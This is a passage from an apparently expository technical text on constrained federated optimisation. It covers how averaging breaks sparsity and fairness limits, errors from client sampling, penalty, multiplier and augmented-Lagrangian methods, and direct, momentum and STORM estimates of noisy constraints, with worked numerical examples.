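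The problem arises because clients threshold their parameters before the server averages them. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two clients have reached (3, 1.4) and (3, −1) before thresholding. Thresholding gives (2, 0.4) and (2, 0), which average to (2, 0.2), so the second parameter stays nonzero because one client kept it. Averaging first gives (3, 0.2), and thresholding then gives (2, 0). Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Federated Dual Averaging, uses this second order. Each client keeps a running total of its gradient steps before thresholding, and the server averages these totals.

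Yuan and colleagues compared dual averaging with Federated Mirror Descent, in which the server averages models that the clients have already thresholded. On a synthetic regression problem where half of the true coefficients were zero and the data distribution varied between clients, Federated Mirror Descent gave the least sparse model of the four methods they ran. Dual averaging recovered most of the true pattern, and did so fastest. It also worked best with a client step size ten times as large. The same happened with low-rank matrices, another non-convex set. When the true matrix had rank 16, dual averaging found that rank in under 100 rounds, while mirror descent converged more slowly in both rank and loss.

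These experiments show that averaging destroys a property that each client had achieved, although strictly no limit was broken, because they used a penalty instead of a hard limit. With a hard cap on the number of non-zero parameters, the server could meet the cap again by keeping only the largest entries of the average. Yuan and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Tong and colleagues, and note that its convergence guarantee worsens as the cap gets tighter.

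They also describe a drawback of averaging that remains when the feasible set is convex. If the best model lies on a curved boundary, each client may find a point on that boundary, but the average of those points will almost surely fall inside it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, while their average has length 0.71. If length is capped at 1, this average is feasible but further inside the boundary than it needs to be, which increases the loss.

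Functional constraints can be non-convex too, and fairness limits often are. Suppose every applicant has two test scores, and a model accepts anyone whose weighted sum of these scores is at least 1. Two clients' models have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each uses only one of the tests. Half of group p scored (3, 0) and the other half (0, 3). Half of group u scored (3, 3) and the other half (0, 0). Each model accepts 50% of both groups, so both have a demographic parity gap of zero on the pooled data. The averaged model, with weights (0.5, 0.5), gives everyone in group p a score of 1.5 and accepts them all, but it still accepts only half of group u, so its gap is 50 percentage points.

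This average can't be repaired with a quick step like thresholding, because projecting onto a functional constraint takes a lot of computation. The risk is smaller when clients' models stay close together. All clients start each round from the same model, so similar data, short steps and few local steps keep their models close. The risk is hard to rule out for neural networks, because a model between two feasible ones isn't guaranteed to be feasible.

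### A small cohort can miss a violation

Under partial participation, the server judges feasibility from the m clients it happened to sample. Suppose there are 20 clients, of which 18 have g_i(w) = −0.1 and two have g_i(w) = 1. The average is G(w) = 0.01, so the model is slightly over the limit. If the server samples six clients, as Upadhyay and colleagues did on their cancer data, the chance that it draws neither of the two is

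(14 × 13) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.48.

In nearly half of all rounds, every sampled client reports −0.1, so the server treats the constraint as satisfied with room to spare. It keeps lowering the loss, which may well make the violation worse. In the other rounds the cohort overstates the violation, with an average of 0.08 if it includes one of the two clients and 0.27 if it includes both. The estimate is unbiased, since its average over all possible cohorts is exactly 0.01, but an algorithm that acts on the estimate's sign is wrong about half the time.

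Each client here measures its own constraint exactly, so the error comes entirely from the differences between clients. If all 20 had g_i(w) = 0.01, sampling a single client would be enough to estimate the constraint without error. Upadhyay and colleagues make the general point that client sampling leaves an error in the estimate even when every sampled client evaluates its constraint exactly. The section on noisy estimates covers how large this error is and how an algorithm can average it away over rounds.

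Averaging over rounds works only if the sampling is fair. If the two clients over the limit are phones that are rarely available for training, the server will receive −0.1 round after round, and averaging those values will not reveal the violation.

The cohort also determines the direction of the correction. If the server detects the violation in a round that includes only one of the two clients, five of the six updates come from clients already within their limits. Even at E = 1, those five updates can move the model away from meeting the other clients' limits, as can happen with too many local steps.

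### Do the clients' gradients make the model rotate?

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Upadhyay and colleagues proposed a more geometric mechanism for violations in FedSGM, a federated switching gradient method. Clients follow the loss gradient while the server's estimate of the constraint is within tolerance, and the constraint gradient otherwise. Near the boundary of the feasible set, the method keeps switching between the two. If the gradients point in different directions, this switching can make the model swing or circle instead of settling.

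Write a_i = ∇f_i(w) and b_i = ∇g_i(w) for client i's gradients, and a and b for their averages over all clients. The argument rests on two matrices:

K_glob = a bᵀ − b aᵀ,

K_loc = (1/n) Σ (a_i b_iᵀ − b_i a_iᵀ).

Here a bᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is a_j b_k. Both matrices are skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, such a matrix rotates any vector by a right angle and rescales it. K_glob is zero when the average loss gradient and the average constraint gradient lie along the same line, and it grows as the angle between their lines increases.

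To see what K_glob has to do with the algorithm, consider "soft" switching, in which clients follow a blend of the two gradients:

d(w) = (1 − σ) a + σ b.

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as G(w) approaches the tolerance, with slope β. If d were the gradient of a single function, its matrix of derivatives would be symmetric, and small steps against d would decrease that function. But σ depends on w, so the matrix also contains the term β(b − a)bᵀ, whose skew-symmetric part is −(β/2) K_glob. K_glob therefore measures how strongly the blend tends to turn the model's path sideways, and a sharper switch (larger β) amplifies the effect.

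The claim about heterogeneity is that clients can add rotation of their own. Let Δa_i = a_i − a and Δb_i = b_i − b be client i's deviations from the averages, and let

V_f = (1/n) Σ ‖Δa_i‖²  and  V_g = (1/n) Σ ‖Δb_i‖²

measure how much the clients' loss gradients and constraint gradients differ. Substituting a_i = a + Δa_i and b_i = b + Δb_i into K_loc gives K_glob, some terms that contain a single deviation, and some that contain two. The deviations sum to zero, so the terms with only one of them cancel, leaving

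K_loc − K_glob = (1/n) Σ (Δa_i Δb_iᵀ − Δb_i Δa_iᵀ).

The size of a matrix here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For any two vectors u and v,

‖u vᵀ − v uᵀ‖² = 2(‖u‖²‖v‖² − (u·v)²) ≤ 2‖u‖²‖v‖².

The triangle inequality and then the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality give

‖K_loc − K_glob‖ ≤ (√2/n) Σ ‖Δa_i‖ ‖Δb_i‖ ≤ √(2 V_f V_g).

If either V_f or V_g is zero, K_loc equals K_glob, so the two matrices can differ only if both the loss and the constraint vary between clients.

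A small example shows that the bound can be tight. Let client 1 have loss gradient (1, 1) and constraint gradient (2, 0), and client 2 have loss gradient (1, −1) and constraint gradient (0, 0). Both averages are (1, 0), so K_glob is zero. The clients deviate by (0, ±1) in the loss and by (±1, 0) in the constraint, so V_f = V_g = 1 and the bound is √2. Client 2 adds nothing to K_loc because its constraint gradient is zero, and half of client 1's term is

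K_loc = [0, −1; 1, 0],

whose norm is exactly √2.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that "rotational drift" may occur in federated training even when the global gradients are perfectly aligned. They suggest dampening it with fewer local steps, a penalty on clients' movement or a different β.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't establish that K_loc affects the model's updates. With E = 1 and full participation, the server's step is −ηa, −ηb or a blend of the two, so it depends on the clients' gradients only through their averages. K_loc would be the relevant matrix if each client set its own σ from its own g_i, because the skew-symmetric parts would then average to −(β/2) K_loc when all clients were in the blending range. In FedSGM, however, all clients use the same σ, which the server computes from its estimate of G.

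K_loc could still matter through local steps or sampling. Suppose the gradients in the example are constant, so the losses and constraints are linear. After E steps on the loss, client 1 has moved by −ηE(1, 1) and client 2 by −ηE(1, −1), so their average has moved by −ηE(1, 0). A constraint round moves the average by the same amount in the same direction. The server's model therefore never moves along the second coordinate, for any E, although K_loc has norm √2 throughout. Local steps add error only when the functions are curved, as in the two-client example at w = 0.7, and K_loc doesn't measure curvature.

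Sampling can push this model sideways. The model moves along (1, 1) if only client 1 takes part in a loss round, and along (1, −1) if only client 2 does. The same would happen if both clients had the constraint gradient (1, 0), which would make K_loc zero. These sideways steps therefore depend on V_f, the disagreement about the loss.

The convergence proof for FedSGM doesn't use K_loc either. It bounds how far a client can drift during a round using the size of the client's steps. If no gradient is longer than L, the squared distances from the starting model add up to at most η²E³L²/3 over the round. This bound would be the same for clients with identical data. The resulting guarantee gets worse as E grows, but has no terms that depend on K_loc, V_f or V_g. The rotation argument is best read as suggesting where to look for instability.

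### What the growing oscillations show

Upadhyay and colleagues observed instability that grew with E, the number of local steps. They trained a classifier on the breast cancer data with 20 clients, sampling ten per round for 500 rounds, and compressed each message to a tenth of its entries. More local steps lowered the loss faster, with diminishing returns, but also made the constraint value swing more widely around its threshold of 0.05. They explain the wider swings with their earlier rotation argument.

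The dataset is the evenly split one described earlier, so the clients' data weren't deliberately made heterogeneous. The 20 clients shared 455 training cases, only about 23 each, so their gradients must have differed somewhat by chance. But the experiment didn't vary how much they differed, so it doesn't show whether heterogeneity caused the swings.

A simpler explanation is that the server checks the constraint only once per round. Suppose that all clients are identical, with loss −w and constraint w − 1 ≤ 0, and that the server switches from reducing the loss to reducing the constraint whenever w − 1 exceeds zero. From w = 1, a loss round with η = 0.1 and E = 1 takes the model to 1.1, and the next round brings it back to 1. With E = 5, the loss round takes it to 1.5 before the server checks again, so the violation is five times as large. The violation therefore grows with E even when the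 clients don't differ and the model has only one parameter, so it cannot rotate.

The results for soft switching are mixed on this point. *Switching Gradient Methods for Constrained Federated Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper on FedSGM, reports that soft switching is steadier near the constraint boundary than hard switching, in which clients follow either one gradient or the other. This fits both explanations, because blending the gradients weakens both overshoot and rotation. If rotation were the main cause, a smaller β should make training steadier still, but on the cancer data Upadhyay and colleagues found training noticeably less stable at β = 20 than at 40, the value their theory recommends. However, a smaller β also makes the clients start correcting earlier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation.

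The other experiments with FedSGM don't separate the explanations. The runs on skewed census data all used E = 2. In the cart-pole task, the clients took one local step and differed in their safety budgets, which shift the value of each g_i without changing its gradient. Isolating the effect of heterogeneity would require repeating the cancer experiment at several levels of skew with all clients taking part, and shortening the steps as E grows so that ηE stays the same.

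## How do penalties and multipliers enforce a limit across clients?

A federation can avoid projection by training on the loss plus a weighted constraint term. A penalty method fixes the weight before training starts, while a multiplier method raises or lowers it with the measured violation.

### Choosing a penalty weight

Penalty-based federated averaging minimises

F(w) + μ max(0, G(w)),

where μ > 0 is the penalty weight. Take the average loss (w − 3)² and the limit w ≤ 1, so that the best feasible model is w = 1. Above the limit, the sum has slope 2(w − 3) + μ, which is zero at w = 3 − μ/2. With μ = 1 the model therefore settles at 2.5, and with μ = 3 at 1.5. It settles at 1 only if μ is at least 4, which is the multiplier for this limit.

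A very large μ also puts the minimum at w = 1, but makes it harder to reach by gradient descent. With μ = 100, the slope just above the limit is 96, so a step with η = 0.05 moves the model from 1 to about −3.8. The model then climbs for 12 steps and crosses the limit, and the next step sends it back again. Keeping these jumps below 0.05 requires a step size of about 0.0005. The model then needs about 400 steps to get from 0 to 1, instead of 4. With μ = 5, the slope is only 1, and η = 0.05 works well.

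Upadhyay and colleagues write that theory requires μ to grow to infinity, which is true of the squared penalty (μ/2) max(0, G(w))². In this example, that penalty always leaves a violation of 4/(2 + μ). In a well-behaved convex problem, the unsquared penalty only needs a μ larger than the multiplier, and the earlier bound from Slater's condition gives a value that is large enough. Here the model w = 0 has a loss of 9 and meets the limit with a margin of 1, and the loss can't be negative, so μ = 9 is enough. The bound doesn't carry over to neural networks.

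The choice of whose violation to penalise also matters in a federation. Clients need the server's help to penalise a violation of the average constraint. In Upadhyay and colleagues' baseline, the server estimates G(w) at the start of each round and tells the clients whether it is above the tolerance. If it is, each client uses the gradient ∇f_i + μ∇g_i for the whole round. Otherwise, each client uses ∇f_i alone.

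Alternatively, each client can penalise its own violation, max(0, g_i(w)), which it can measure at every local step without communication. This is stricter because one client's slack no longer offsets another's excess. In the earlier example with limits w ≤ 1 and w ≥ −1, the average constraint is −1 everywhere, so a penalty on it is always zero and the model settles at 3. Penalising each client's own violation brings the model to 1, but only if μ is at least 8, because averaging over two clients halves the one penalty that applies. If only one client in 100 were over its limit, μ would have to be at least 400.

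### Adjusting the weight during training

A multiplier method works with the Lagrangian F(w) + λG(w) and updates both the model and the weight:

w ← w − η(∇F(w) + λ∇G(w)),

λ ← max(0, λ + κG(w)).

Here κ is the step size for the multiplier. The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while there is slack. Methods that update both the model and the multiplier in this way are called primal-dual. For an average constraint, one round runs as follows.

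1. The server sends w and λ to the clients.
2. Each client measures g_i(w) on its own data, then takes E gradient steps on f_i + λg_i.
3. Each client returns its new model and the number g_i(w).
4. The server averages the models, averages the numbers to get G(w), and updates λ.

This adds one number in each direction to the messages sent in federated averaging. If the constraint must hold for every client, each client can keep its own λ_i and update it locally. Later sections cover methods built on the same idea: CLIMB, which uses multipliers as client weights; FedFair and bounded group loss for group fairness; and primal-dual policy learning for safety.

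Suppose two clients have losses (w − 2)² and (w − 4)² and constraints g_1(w) = w − 0.5 and g_2(w) = w − 1.5. The average constraint is w ≤ 1, the best feasible model is w = 1, and the right multiplier is again 4. The table shows three rounds with E = 1, η = 0.25 and κ = 1, starting from w = 2 and λ = 0.

| Round | w | λ | g_1, g_2 | Models returned | New w | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
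| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0, 1.0 | 1.625, 2.625 | 2.125 | 4.0 |

After three rounds, the multiplier λ is at the right value, but it keeps rising because the model is still over the limit. Two rounds later, the model is exactly at 1, but λ has reached 5.69, so the model falls to 0.37 before turning back. *Feasible Learning* (2025), which studies multipliers on a single machine, attributes this overshoot to the delay between meeting a constraint and lowering its multiplier enough.

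The swings in this example shrink by more than half each time, but that depends on κ. With κ = 0.25, the model approaches the limit without crossing it and comes within 0.05 of it after 22 rounds. With κ = 0.05, getting that close takes about 140 rounds, and with κ = 2 the model never settles. The starting multiplier also matters. Starting from λ = 40 would move the model from 2 to −7.5 in one round.

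A multiplier can remove a violation caused by client drift and still leave the model with a higher loss than necessary. In the earlier example, the clients have losses w² and 9(w − 1)², the limit is w ≥ 0.8, and federated averaging with five local steps settles at w = 0.709. A multiplier would keep rising until the measured violation was gone, leaving the model at w = 0.8 with λ of about 0.49. However, the best model is at w = 0.9, where the limit doesn't bind and the correct multiplier is zero.

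### An augmented Lagrangian method with a guarantee

Several federated methods had already used penalties or Lagrangians for particular tasks, such as fairness or class imbalance. He and colleagues point out that these came with no rigorous guarantee of feasibility or optimality, and in 2023 they proposed what they describe as the first federated algorithm for general constraints. It solves

minimise Σ f_i(w)  subject to  g_0(w) ≤ 0  and  g_i(w) ≤ 0 for every client i,

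where g_0 depends on data that the server holds itself. An average constraint also fits this form, through the tradeable allowances described earlier, whose total the server can check without any data.

The method replaces λ_i g_i(w) with a term that combines a multiplier and a squared penalty:

(1/2μ) (max(0, λ_i + μg_i(w))² − λ_i²).

The gradient of this term is max(0, λ_i + μg_i(w)) ∇g_i(w), so the constraint's weight is the multiplier, built up from past violations, plus μ times the current violation. The loss plus these terms is called the augmented Lagrangian. The method approximately minimises it, updates each multiplier to max(0, λ_i + μg_i(w)), and repeats.

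With the loss (w − 3)², the limit w ≤ 1 and μ = 2, successive exact minimisations give w = 2, 1.5 and 1.25, while the multiplier rises to 2, 3 and 3.5. The violation halves each time, although μ stays fixed. A squared penalty alone with μ = 2 would stay at w = 2. The full method adds a proximal term, ‖w − w_k‖²/(2μ), where w_k is the model from the previous repetition. This term gives each minimisation problem a single solution and keeps the model from moving too far at once.

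Each part of the problem depends on data that only one party holds, so the clients and the server can split the computation. They do this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each client its own copy u_i of the model and a second multiplier ν_i for the consensus condition u_i = w. One communication round has four steps.

1. The server finds a w that balances its own constraint term against staying close to the clients' latest messages, and sends it out.
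2. Each client approximately minimises its own part of the augmented Lagrangian plus ν_i·(u_i − w) + (ρ_i/2)‖u_i − w‖², where ρ_i sets how closely its copy must follow w.
3. The client updates ν_i ← ν_i + ρ_i(u_i − w). It sends back u_i + ν_i/ρ_i and one number that measures how far its part is from solved.
4. The server adds up these numbers and stops once the total is small enough.

The solver is "inexact" because the server and clients solve their own problems only up to a tolerance, which shrinks from round to round. When the solver stops, each client updates λ_i locally and reports only the largest change in its multipliers. The server can check feasibility from these reports because the new λ_i is at least λ_i + μg_i(w), which means g_i(w) can't exceed the change divided by μ.

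The consensus multipliers also correct client drift. Once client i has solved its local problem accurately, ν_i equals minus the gradient of that client's part, so at the solution it cancels the client's pull towards its own optimum. The shared model then solves every client's local problem, and the resting-point error from the previous section doesn't arise. The proof doesn't require the clients' data to be similar.

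When the method stops, no constraint exceeds its limit by more than ε_2, and any constraint with a positive multiplier is within ε_2 of its limit. Each component of the Lagrangian's gradient is within ε_1 of zero. This condition controls the loss less directly than the earlier definition of an ε-solution does. The number of communication rounds grows at most in proportion to max(1/ε_1², 1/ε_2²), apart from logarithmic factors, so tightening both tolerances tenfold can take about 100 times as many rounds.

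The proof assumes convex, differentiable losses and constraints, gradients that don't change too abruptly, and a problem for which correct multipliers exist. It also assumes that every client takes part in every round and computes with all of its data.

He et al. compared their method with a centralised version that had all the data in one place. In their Neyman-Pearson tests, every client's class-1 loss had to be at most 0.2. The results are averages over ten runs on a breast cancer dataset.

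| Clients | Class-0 loss, federated | Class-0 loss, centralised | Mean class-1 loss, federated | Largest class-1 loss, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The class-0 loss rises by 70% when the number of clients goes from one to 20. It rises by almost as much in the centralised version, which has the same 20 limits to meet, so the rise comes from requiring every client to meet its limit and not from keeping the data apart. Bringing the worst client down to 0.2 requires bringing the average client down to 0.16. Two other datasets showed the same pattern, and the federated and centralised losses never differed by more than 3.4% on average.

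They also capped the difference in loss between two groups at 0.1, using census records for 22,654 people split across up to 20 clients and 5,659 people at the server. This constraint isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover it, but the method still met the limit at the server and at every client, with a loss within 0.5% of the centralised loss. The experiment had no separate test set, so it shows that the method solves the training problem but not whether the limit would hold for new people.

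Neither experiment is a strong test of how the method handles differences between clients' data. The Neyman-Pearson clients had equal amounts of data and equal class ratios, and the census experiment wasn't designed to make clients differ. The settings also differed greatly between tasks, with μ at 300 in one and 10 in the other, and ρ_i going from 0.01 to 10⁸.

He and colleagues left partial participation, random batches and a guarantee for non-convex problems to future work. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed optimization*, later developed a wider family of augmented Lagrangian algorithms for networks with or without a central server, and reported strong performance when clients' data differ substantially. This supports using augmented Lagrangians to bring differing clients to a common model, as the ADMM rounds do. In 2026, both Upadhyay and colleagues and Luo and colleagues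 addressed partial participation and random batches, but they replaced multipliers with switching.

### What happens to an absent client's multiplier?

If each client keeps its own multiplier λ_i, the multiplier of a client that misses a round stays at its old value while the model continues to change. Luo and colleagues call the resulting instability "dual drift".

Suppose two of 20 clients take part in each round, so each returns every ten rounds on average. One client may leave with its multiplier λ_i at 4 and return after the model has come well within that client's limit. The client still applies a weight of 4 and pushes the model further than necessary. Another client may leave with λ_i = 0 just before the model breaks that client's limit. Its multiplier then needs several visits, and so dozens of rounds, to build up. A phone that takes part only once never uses an updated multiplier,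 so client-held multipliers suit a few hospitals much better than millions of phones.

The consensus multipliers in ADMM have a related problem when clients miss a round. *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (2026) analyses a method in which the server also updates the multipliers of absent clients, by assuming that each would have ended the round at the average of the participants' models. An absent client's multiplier is then wrong by a constant times the distance between that average and the model the client would have produced. This error grows as clients' data become more different, and solving the local problems more accurately doesn't remove it. A version of He and colleagues' method with partial participation would have to handle both kinds of stale multiplier.

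A single multiplier λ for an average constraint doesn't go stale, because the server updates it every round from whichever clients are present. The updates are noisy, but they use the size of the estimated violation as well as its sign. In the earlier example where a cohort of six misses a violation in nearly half of all rounds, the errors cancel over time as long as λ stays above zero. They don't cancel at zero, because λ can rise from there but can't fall.

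### How much tuning do these methods need?

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that penalty and primal-dual methods suffer from a "tuning curse". To show this, they ran both on Neyman-Pearson classification with many penalty weights and starting multipliers, and compared the results with their own switching methods. The penalty weights listed in the January 2026 version of their paper are 0.001, 0.5, 2, 20 and 100. With 0.001 and 0.5 the model ended up infeasible, and with 100 training made poor progress, which matches the one-dimensional example. They mention no particular failure at 2 or 20, so the usable weights may well span a tenfold range.

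On the census data in the same version, a penalty method with a well-chosen μ did about as well as hard switching, but soft switching beat both. The experiments tried only three values of μ (0.1, 1 and 10). In the later version, the penalty method was too conservative and ended with a higher loss than the paper's best switching methods.

Luo and colleagues tested the every-client constraint on the same cancer data and found that their switching method reached a lower worst-client loss than either baseline while satisfying the constraint about equally well. Their primal-dual baseline started from λ = 2.5, with a multiplier step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.1 on the loss. Since a loss can't be negative, the multiplier could fall by at most 0.001 per update. With one update per round, it would still be at least 1.5 after all 1,000 rounds. Such a baseline is bound to be sensitive to its starting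 multiplier because the multiplier adapts so slowly.

Both groups were promoting a rival method that also needs tuning. Luo and colleagues' method has a parameter that controls how strongly it concentrates on the worst clients, and they set it to 6,400 for the cancer data and 1 for the census data. Neither group compared its method with that of He and colleagues, which uses a squared term to make the multipliers steadier. Both groups also split the cancer data evenly among the clients. The comparisons show that simple penalty and primal-dual methods can fail when badly tuned, but not that differences between clients make tuning harder.

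### What does each limit cost?

Multipliers are most useful when there are many separate limits. *Feasible Learning* gives every training example its own limit and multiplier. Once the model meets a limit with room to spare, its multiplier falls and training puts less weight on that example. A single penalty weight μ can't adapt like this, because a value large enough for the hardest limit is larger than the others need and forces training to take small steps on all of them.

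A multiplier measures how quickly the loss would fall as its limit is loosened. Suppose three hospitals train a model together and finish with multipliers of 4, 0.3 and 0. Loosening the first hospital's limit slightly would lower the loss most, and loosening the third's wouldn't lower it at all, so the hospitals know which limit to renegotiate first. Basic penalty and switching methods return a model without these multipliers.

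A multiplier indicates how changing a limit would affect the objective only for small changes, and only if training has found the right multipliers. Drift can distort them, as in the example where a limit that had no effect on the objective had a multiplier of 0.49. For neural networks, the theory doesn't guarantee that correct multipliers exist. *Feasible Learning* notes that if no model can meet a limit, its multiplier grows without end. A multiplier that is still rising when training stops may therefore belong to a limit that is impossible to meet or to one that can be met only by making the objective much worse.

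## What happens when the server sees only a noisy estimate of the constraint?

Noise in the constraint estimate harms a switching method more than noise in the gradients does. Gradient errors with a mean of zero largely cancel over many rounds. The constraint estimate only determines whether clients follow the loss gradient or the constraint gradient, so a large overestimate in one round doesn't offset underestimates in several others. In the revised version of the FedSGM paper, Upadhyay and colleagues work out how large this noise can be and compare three ways of estimating the constraint.

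### Two sources of noise

In round t, the server samples m clients, and each client evaluates the constraint on B random examples. The server averages the results to get an estimate Ĝ_t. The variance of its error is at most

V = σ_pp²/m + σ_val²/(mB).

Here σ_pp measures how much the constraint values differ between clients, and σ_val measures how much they vary between examples within a client.

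Suppose σ_pp = 0.2, σ_val = 0.5, m = 6 and B = 1. Then V is about 0.048, and the typical error √V is 0.22. If the true constraint value is 0.15, the tolerance is 0.05 and the errors are normally distributed, the estimate falls below the tolerance in about a third of rounds. In those rounds the server keeps lowering the loss, although the true violation is three times the tolerance.

More local data helps only up to a point. Ten examples per client reduce the typical error to 0.10, but even unlimited examples would leave 0.08, which is above the tolerance. This remaining error comes from differences between clients. Only a larger cohort reduces it, and it disappears when every client takes part. A large federation would need 16 clients per round to bring it down to 0.05, even if each client evaluated its constraint exactly.

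### Direct, momentum and STORM estimates

The server compares a number Z_t with the tolerance, and the three methods differ in how they compute it:

direct:  Z_t = Ĝ_t

momentum:  Z_t = (1 − α) Z_{t−1} + α Ĝ_t

STORM:  Z_t = Ĝ_t + (1 − α)(Z_{t−1} − Ĝ_t⁻)

All three start from Z_0 = Ĝ_0. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter of the same name. Ĝ_t⁻ is the constraint value of the previous model, w_{t−1}, measured on the same clients and examples as Ĝ_t.

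Momentum averages estimates over roughly the last 1/α rounds, which lowers the variance of the noise from V to αV/(2 − α). With α = 0.2 the variance falls to V/9, so a typical error of 0.22 falls to 0.07. However, the average lags behind the true value when G changes, because the older estimates were made on earlier models. If G rises by c every round, the momentum estimate settles at (1 − α)c/α below the true value, which is 4c for α = 0.2. A smaller α removes more noise but increases the lag. Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Unified High-Probability Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Estimation*, call this lag "deterministic", because it would remain even if every measurement were exact.

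STORM stands for stochastic recursive momentum. Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, introduced it for estimating gradients without very large batches. Its update is easier to understand in another form:

Z_t = (1 − α)(Z_{t−1} + Ĝ_t − Ĝ_t⁻) + α Ĝ_t.

This is the momentum update, except that the server first shifts the old estimate by the measured change in the constraint between the previous model and the current one. Using the same sample for both models makes this change much less noisy than either measurement. A client with an unusually high constraint value under one model will also have a high value under the other, so most of the excess cancels in the difference. With separate samples, the difference would have twice the variance of a single measurement.

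The table shows a model whose constraint value rises by 0.1 per round, with α = 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05. The direct estimate is the constraint value measured on the current model.

| Round | True G | Direct (Ĝ_t) | Same sample, previous model (Ĝ_t⁻) | Momentum | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 | – | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
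| 3 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The true value exceeds the tolerance from round 3 onwards. The direct estimate gives a false alarm in round 2, misses the violation in rounds 3 and 4, and detects it in round 5. Momentum never detects it. STORM also gives a false alarm in round 2, but from round 3 it stays within 0.04 of the true value. In round 3, for example, the sample shows a rise of 0.10, from −0.20 to −0.10. STORM therefore raises its old estimate from 0.09 to 0.19 and computes 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × (−0.10) = 0.13.

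This example favours STORM in two ways. First, the constraint value moves by twice the tolerance in every round. If it moved by 0.01 per round, momentum would lag by at most 0.04. Second, the sampling error is exactly the same for both models, so it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. In practice the two errors differ slightly, and the gap between them grows with the distance the model has moved.

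### How estimation error enters the guarantee

For convex losses and constraints, the proofs for all three methods follow the same argument. Suppose the estimate Z_t is always within Γ of the true value G(w_t). In a loss round, Z_t ≤ ε, so G(w_t) ≤ ε + Γ. In a constraint round, Z_t > ε, so G(w_t) > ε − Γ. A standard argument about gradient steps shows that the sum of F(w_t) − F(w⋆) over the loss rounds plus the sum of G(w_t) over the constraint rounds is at most T × R, where R is the error that would remain even with perfect constraint estimates.

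With the tolerance set to ε = Γ + R, every constraint round adds more than R to the total, so the T rounds can't all be constraint rounds. The loss rounds must also have an average gap of at most R, or the total would exceed T × R. The method returns the average of the models from the loss rounds. This averaged model has a loss at most R above that of the best feasible model, and it violates the constraint by at most ε + Γ = 2Γ + R.

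The table shows how the bounds depend on the number of rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Estimate | Bound on the loss gap | Bound on the violation | Rounds needed to halve the violation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) + √V | No number is enough near √V |
| Momentum | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| STORM | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |

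With the direct estimate, more rounds don't reduce the noise, so the bound on the violation never falls below a multiple of √V. The noise enters the bound through Γ = √(2V log(10T/δ)), where T is the number of rounds and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For V = 0.048, T = 2,500 and δ = 0.05, 2Γ is about 2.25, or 45 times a tolerance of 0.05. The actual violation may be far smaller, but this guarantee is useless for a safety limit.

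The exponent for momentum comes from balancing three errors. Averaging leaves noise of order √α. The average also lags behind the current model, which adds an error of order η/α, because the model moves about η per round and the average reaches back about 1/α rounds. Short steps slow training, which adds an error of order 1/(ηT). Choosing α = T^(−1/2) and η proportional to T^(−3/4) makes all three errors shrink as T^(−1/4).

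STORM replaces the lag with random errors that have a mean of zero. Their sum grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so over 1/α rounds it is of order η/√α. This allows longer steps. With α = T^(−2/3) and η proportional to T^(−2/3), all three errors shrink as T^(−1/3).

The same exponents occur in the theory of noisy gradients, where momentum helps less. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) notes that momentum reduces gradient noise but leaves the rate at the T^(−1/4) of plain stochastic gradient descent, while STORM reaches T^(−1/3). For constraint estimates, the violation bound shrinks to zero with momentum but not without it.

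### Should the server use more rounds or larger batches?

With all constants set to one, reaching a bound of 0.05 takes 160,000 rounds with momentum and 8,000 with STORM. These figures are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a training run.

The server can also keep the direct estimate and ask clients for larger batches. By the same rough count, this takes only 400 rounds, but each client must evaluate about 400 examples per round. If every client takes part, each makes 160,000 evaluations in total. With STORM, the total per client is 8,000 times a small fixed batch size. Safe-EF, an earlier federated switching method whose proof Upadhyay and colleagues dispute, uses large batches.

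STORM therefore needs fewer evaluations but about 20 times as many rounds. This makes it a poor choice for a few hospitals that can all take part and have plenty of data, since communication is usually a greater burden than evaluation. If they evaluate the constraint on all their training data, V is zero and the direct estimate is the best of the three. When the clients are phones, most are absent from any given round and no batch size removes the first term of V, so averaging over rounds is the practical way to reduce the error.

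The total work STORM needs grows as 1/ε³ as the target ε shrinks. Luo and colleagues had already achieved this rate for switching on a single machine, improving on the previous 1/ε⁴. In *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints*, Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026) describe a primal-dual method whose work grows only as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and prove that estimating a noisy constraint value can't take less. Their guarantee is for the expected error, and the method uses batches and multipliers on a single machine. It is an open question whether a federated method could match this rate with most clients absent.

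### Losses that are only weakly convex

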